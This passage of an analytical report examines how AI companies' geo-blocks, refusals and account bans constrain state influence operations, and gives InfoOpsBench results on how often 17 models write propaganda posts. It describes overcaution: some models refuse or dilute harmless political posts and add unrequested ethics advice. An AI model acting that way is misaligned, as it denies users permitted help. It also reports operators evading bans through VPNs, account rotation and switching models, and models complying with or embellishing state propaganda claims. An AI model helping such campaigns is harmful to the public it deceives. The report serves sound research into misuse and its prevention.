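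These cases show that determined users can get past a block, but not how many people it stops, because someone in Tehran or Moscow who tries to sign up, fails and gives up doesn't appear in a threat report. Blocks may also make it harder for a whole ministry to adopt a model, since it can't easily buy a thousand subscriptions to a service that isn't sold in its country. In October 2025 OpenAI said that the accounts it had banned for apparent links to Chinese government bodies looked like individuals using ChatGPT on their own rather than large-scale institutional use. But China has its own reasons for keeping officials off American software, so OpenAI's block may have had little to do with this.

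A block based on location also misses people who work abroad. Anthropic removed a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to produce material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, the successor to the Wagner Group's influence work. The station aired the material every day and local news outlets picked it up, which put the operation in Category 4.

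### Refusals

The best-documented refusal comes from peacetime. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to advise the user linked to Chinese law enforcement on a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI, the plan had six parts, including hostile comments about Takaichi, complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents, and cheerful posts about life in Inner Mongolia.

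The campaign apparently went ahead anyway. The status report that the user brought to ChatGPT at the end of the month covered five of the plan's six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had also asked Japanese influencers for support.

ChatGPT's refusal seems to have hindered the operators very little. The user already had a plan and wanted ChatGPT to improve it, so the operators could go ahead with the version they had. The campaign did poorly, and the most viewed meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. But this is weak evidence that the refusal made a difference, because campaigns that did use ChatGPT have often done just as badly.

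It isn't clear which models, if any, replaced ChatGPT in this campaign. In another report, the user claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, running them locally. OpenAI couldn't confirm this claim, which was about the province's covert work in general. One Pixiv account labeled four of its five cartoons about Takaichi as AI-generated, and they don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models.

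ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, but the user kept access to it and went on using it to edit status reports. This continued use helped OpenAI's investigators. If the company had banned the user in mid-October, it might never have learned that the campaign went ahead or found the hashtag that led to the posts. OpenAI hasn't said whether it left the account open on purpose.

Other refusals also stopped part of the work. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had declined to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. The same group of users did get the models to write comments blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants for a user who wanted to provoke action by the security forces. The user carried on with other material.

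In each case the model refused a request that was plainly harmful no matter who made it. A complaint about electricity bills belongs in OpenAI's "gray zone" because thousands of Americans could sincerely write the same sentence.

### InfoOpsBench

InfoOpsBench, which Quelle and colleagues published in July 2026, tests refusals across many models. The researchers work at pattrn.ai, which monitors media outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Its monitoring system collects about a million articles and posts a week and extracts specific claims from them. A language model rates how harmful each claim would be if it were false and many people believed it, and a second model checks the claim against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. The benchmark uses only claims with high harm ratings, and its scores exclude any that the second model found to be true.

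Each week the researchers sample 50 claims and ask every model to write social media content supporting them. They word each request in four ways, none of which mentions propaganda or where the claim came from. A separate model, Mistral Small 3.1, then judges whether each reply contains something a person could post, whether the state's claim is still in it, and whether the model made the claim more harmful, left it as it was or weakened it. A model "complies" if the claim in its reply is at least as harmful as the original. A reply that weakens or drops the claim doesn't count as compliance, even if a person could post it.

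The benchmark covered 17 models from eight providers. As a control, the researchers made the same kinds of request about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France's hosting of the 2024 Olympics.

| Provider | Models | Complied with state claims | Made the claim worse | Complied with harmless facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 9.0–13.2% | 0–1.1% | 70–72% |
| Moonshot | 1 | 25.3% | 0.7% | 88% |
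| OpenAI | 3 | 44.5–53.6% | 0–0.2% | 95–97% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 61.7–66.6% | 4.2–17.3% | 96% |
| Google | 3 | 63.8–78.3% | 1.5–9.5% | 97–100% |
| Meta | 1 | 66.5% | 15.8% | 91% |
| Z.ai | 1 | 75.6% | 6.1% | 99% |
| Mistral | 3 | 87.9–90.7% | 62.2–66.5% | 95–97% |

Most of these models would give a propagandist what they wanted more than half the time. The most willing came from Mistral, a French company, rather than from a Chinese or American one. Mistral's small models also invented details in most replies. One added a claim, absent from the original, about turning deadly pathogens into weapons.

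The companies' written policies poorly predicted how often their models complied. OpenAI forbids political campaigning, but its models complied about half the time. Anthropic had relaxed its written rules less than a year earlier, yet its models complied least often. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post in every case but often weakened the claim or left it out, while Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a post in only 19 per cent of cases.

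Anthropic's figure is low partly because its models are cautious about political posts of any kind. They failed to comply with more than a quarter of the requests about harmless facts. Haiku often wrote the post but added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. This caution also affects ordinary users who want, for example, a post about the Olympics.

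Moonshot had the best score of any Chinese company, but some of what looks like resistance to propaganda in Chinese models is probably censorship. The researchers also tried 50 factual statements critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 complied with 24 per cent of those requests, compared with 88 per cent for the harmless facts. The company's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests before they reached the model. The gap was wider for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which complied with 96 per cent of requests for harmless facts and 18 per cent of those critical of China. Z.ai's model complied at nearly the same rate for both, so this isn't true of every Chinese developer.

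A newer model can also be less strict than the one it replaces. Claude Opus 5 complied 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Some of the newest models had only about a week of results, and the judge disagreed with human reviewers on roughly one reply in 13, so gaps of a few points between models may not be meaningful, but the gap between 9 and 91 per cent is far too large to explain this way.

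If every request had the same independent chance of success, an operator using Haiku would need about 11 requests for each usable post, and one using Ministral 14B would need just over one. Eleven requests would cost little. In practice, a model that rejects a claim once will often reject it again, so the operator might never get some posts at all, and repeated requests for the same rejected post would stand out in Anthropic's logs. But the operator can use Ministral instead, so how much companies' rules constrain operators depends more on the most permissive adequate model than on the average one.

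The benchmark can't show whether any state was constrained. It tests how a model responds to a single request in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more in other languages. It doesn't test whether a provider would notice and ban the account. Also, not every compliant reply breaks a provider's rules. The claims include predictions and opinions, and a person who sincerely believes that Ukraine can't win is entitled to get help writing a post about it.

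All the claims come from Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, so the results can neither support nor refute the charge that models are stricter with America's adversaries than with its friends. Researchers could easily run the same test on claims from Israeli, Ukrainian and American government sources, matched for harm and accuracy.

### Bans and where the users go

Bans have at least interrupted some operations. The campaign that OpenAI called A2Z, Nimmo's example of one that moved to another company's models, went quiet for about ten weeks before the move. OpenAI later linked the people behind it to the commercial persona service that Anthropic exposed in 2025.

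A ten-week pause is long during an election or a military offensive, but it is a minor nuisance to a firm that plans to be in business for years. It is also unclear how much of the pause OpenAI caused. The operators may have been looking for another model, waiting for a client to pay, or staying inactive because they knew somebody had noticed them.

In a similar case, also from peacetime, OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to its platform. Anthropic then found an account using Claude to write batches of 50 tweets praising a Kenyan minister, and banned it. Anthropic found no sign of government involvement and put the activity in Category 1. The case shows how easily such work can appear on a second company's model, and how a tip from a competitor can help end it sooner.

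Some banned users return to the same company's models. Stop News and Storm-2035 both returned to ChatGPT after their first bans. A man in Bangladesh who wrote fake news in support of an opposition party rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects him to try again and has built detection methods based on his habits.

Many operators also use several models at once, so losing one account takes away only one of their tools and does not necessarily displace them to a new model. The person behind No Bell wrote articles with ChatGPT while apparently making images with Google's Gemini. The Stop News operators had ChatGPT write instructions for another company's video generator.

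Bans might still be worthwhile because of what the provider learns and publishes. After OpenAI and Meta publicly described Stop News, the French agency VIGINUM found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically". OpenAI saw the same change in the accounts it banned later, which mostly produced text. Publicity seems to have made the operators give up this technique, although they continued the campaign. Companies can also threaten legal action. KQED reported that Meta banned Stoic and sent it a cease and desist letter.

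Anthropic argues that a provider can stop an influence operation before it has an audience, because the provider sees the work at an early stage. It says it did this in several of the nine cases it published in September 2026. The claim is plausible but hard to check, because most influence operations never find an audience, and many of those Anthropic reported might have failed anyway.

It is easier to verify what AI companies have learned about state campaigns than whether their rules have constrained them. Account records let Anthropic name three Iranian institutions, and showed OpenAI how the people running a Chinese police campaign reported on their work. No outside researcher could have learned as much from the posts. An operator who moves to a private model no longer leaves these records with the company. Stricter enforcement could therefore mean that the public learns of fewer campaigns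 and understands those less well, even if the total number stayed the same.

Some operators still use American models. The two groups of Chinese users that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 used one, through VPNs, to criticise American technology policy, although they could have used DeepSeek or Qwen. OpenAI said it didn't know why they hadn't. The Iranian officials had a similar choice and chose Claude. Perhaps the American models wrote better English, or were more convenient because the staff already used them at home. Either way, people wouldn't put up with VPNs and foreign phone numbers unless they thought the product was better than a free one.

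A ban can hurt an operator, at least for now, by taking away a model they wanted to use, such as Claude or ChatGPT. CopyCop used private models and published their failed output, which suggests what the loss can look like. The loss should shrink as open-weight models improve, and Olejnik's experiments suggest that it may already be close to nothing for short comments.

To find out whether bans constrain operators, researchers would have to measure how much a campaign published everywhere, with any model or none, before and after a ban. They would also have to compare the change with that in similar campaigns that nobody banned during the same weeks. A provider can report that a banned user's requests fell to zero, but this does not show whether the ban constrained the campaign, because the ban itself stops those requests.

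Suppose a banned campaign falls from 100 posts a day to 60, while similar campaigns fall from 100 to 90 because the news has moved on. The ban would then account for about 30 of the 40 posts lost each day. If the banned campaign returned to 90 within a month, the constraint would have been temporary. Researchers would want to make the same comparison for number of languages, writing quality and staff size, since an operator might keep up the volume by hiring people.

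Providers could go further and vary when they close accounts. Investigators often watch an account for a while before closing it. For campaigns that pose little danger, a company could randomly choose which to close immediately and which to close three weeks later, and ask outside researchers to measure both groups. No provider has published such a test.

### Customers and allies

Most of the governments in AI companies' threat reports can't legally buy the companies' products. It is harder to tell how the rules affect governments that can.

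OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban national security and intelligence uses unless the company has reviewed and approved them. Meta's rules for Llama forbid military use, but in November 2024 Meta opened the models to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Anthropic announced in June 2024 that selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, which its general policy didn't allow. It said that its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, weapons design and malicious hacking would still apply to those agencies.

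Of the three exceptions, only Anthropic's announcement dealt with influence work directly. Its wording is open to dispute, because "disinformation" usually means false information. A military unit that spread accurate news through invented local journalists might say that the disinformation ban didn't cover it. Anthropic's separate ban on coordinated fake accounts would seem to cover it, unless a contract changed that ban as well.

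The companies' contracts with governments matter more than their public policies, but outsiders can't read most of the contract terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. The announcements didn't say whether the companies' rules on deception would apply to military information support operations. There is no public evidence that any of the four companies has supplied the influence software that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy.

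In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the company's rules for the Pentagon's use of Claude, but the disputed rules did not concern shaping opinion. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a risk to its supply chain. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and the limits it publicised concerned domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

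Neither side's publicised limits covered influence operations. That doesn't mean anyone used a model for them, or that either company agreed to it. But a contract that permits every lawful use would affect them, because American law allows the armed forces to run influence campaigns abroad. Under such a contract, a provider's ban on fake personas no longer binds the customer unless the contract includes the ban separately, whereas a Russian agency doing the same work would lose its account.

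The companies have sometimes acted against America's friends. Besides Stoic, the most important example is the United Arab Emirates. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had removed an account that it linked with high confidence to Emirati government officials. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The work included files on UN experts who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan, and testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. Neither speech was to mention the Emirates. Anthropic couldn't confirm that the material had reached its intended audiences.

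This operation is also a wartime case because it served one side in Sudan's civil war. Anthropic named the government, described the deception and rated the operation Category 3, much as it did with Iran.

The same set of cases includes two operations aimed at Iran or its region by people who were not working for the Iranian government. In one, supporters of the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, used Claude to impersonate a real activist in conversations with his contacts inside Iran. The other involved a surveillance platform that Anthropic tied to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, which had also prepared more than 255 fake social media identities. Anthropic banned both, so it doesn't ignore deception just because the target is an American adversary. Neither case shows what it would do if the customer were the American or Israeli government.

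Anthropic's treatment of Russian state media is harder to compare. One of the four users it banned worked for a Russian state-owned outlet and had Claude write tickers, captions and scripts for live broadcasts. A state broadcaster's captions are closer to public diplomacy than to a covert operation, because viewers can see whose channel they are watching. Other users in the group disguised the origin of their stories, and Western governments have imposed sanctions on several of the outlets, so Anthropic had other grounds for the bans. To treat states equally, Anthropic would have to say which part of this conduct broke the rules and apply the same test to an ally's contractors, though it wouldn't have to ban every government's press office.

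Israel's disclosed programme would be the obvious place for AI companies to apply their rules. None of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report is an Israeli government campaign. OpenAI's reports of June, August and October 2026 cover operations from China, Russia and Iran. No provider has said publicly that it banned, warned or cleared Clock Tower X, SparkFire or Piro.

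That silence has several possible explanations. The contractors may have used open-weight models or models from companies that publish no threat reports. A provider may not have looked at the work, may have decided that public registration made it acceptable, or may have taken action privately. SparkFire hasn't disclosed which model handles its text messages, so it isn't clear whose rules apply.

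If SparkFire used Claude, Anthropic's policy would require it to tell people in the automated part of its conversations that they were dealing with an AI. If it used ChatGPT, OpenAI's terms would forbid it to pass the messages off as written by a human. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning and lobbying might also apply, whether or not the recipients knew of Israel's involvement, but the policy doesn't define either term precisely enough to be sure. Registering with the Justice Department satisfies an American law but doesn't change what a company's terms require.

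Usage policies bind customers, and Clock Tower X doesn't need an OpenAI account to publish an article on the websites that ChatGPT's search may find, so publishing one breaks no usage policy. For the text messages and the Hanover Institute's articles, the providers' records would show whether the contractors were customers and, if so, whether the work was within the rules.
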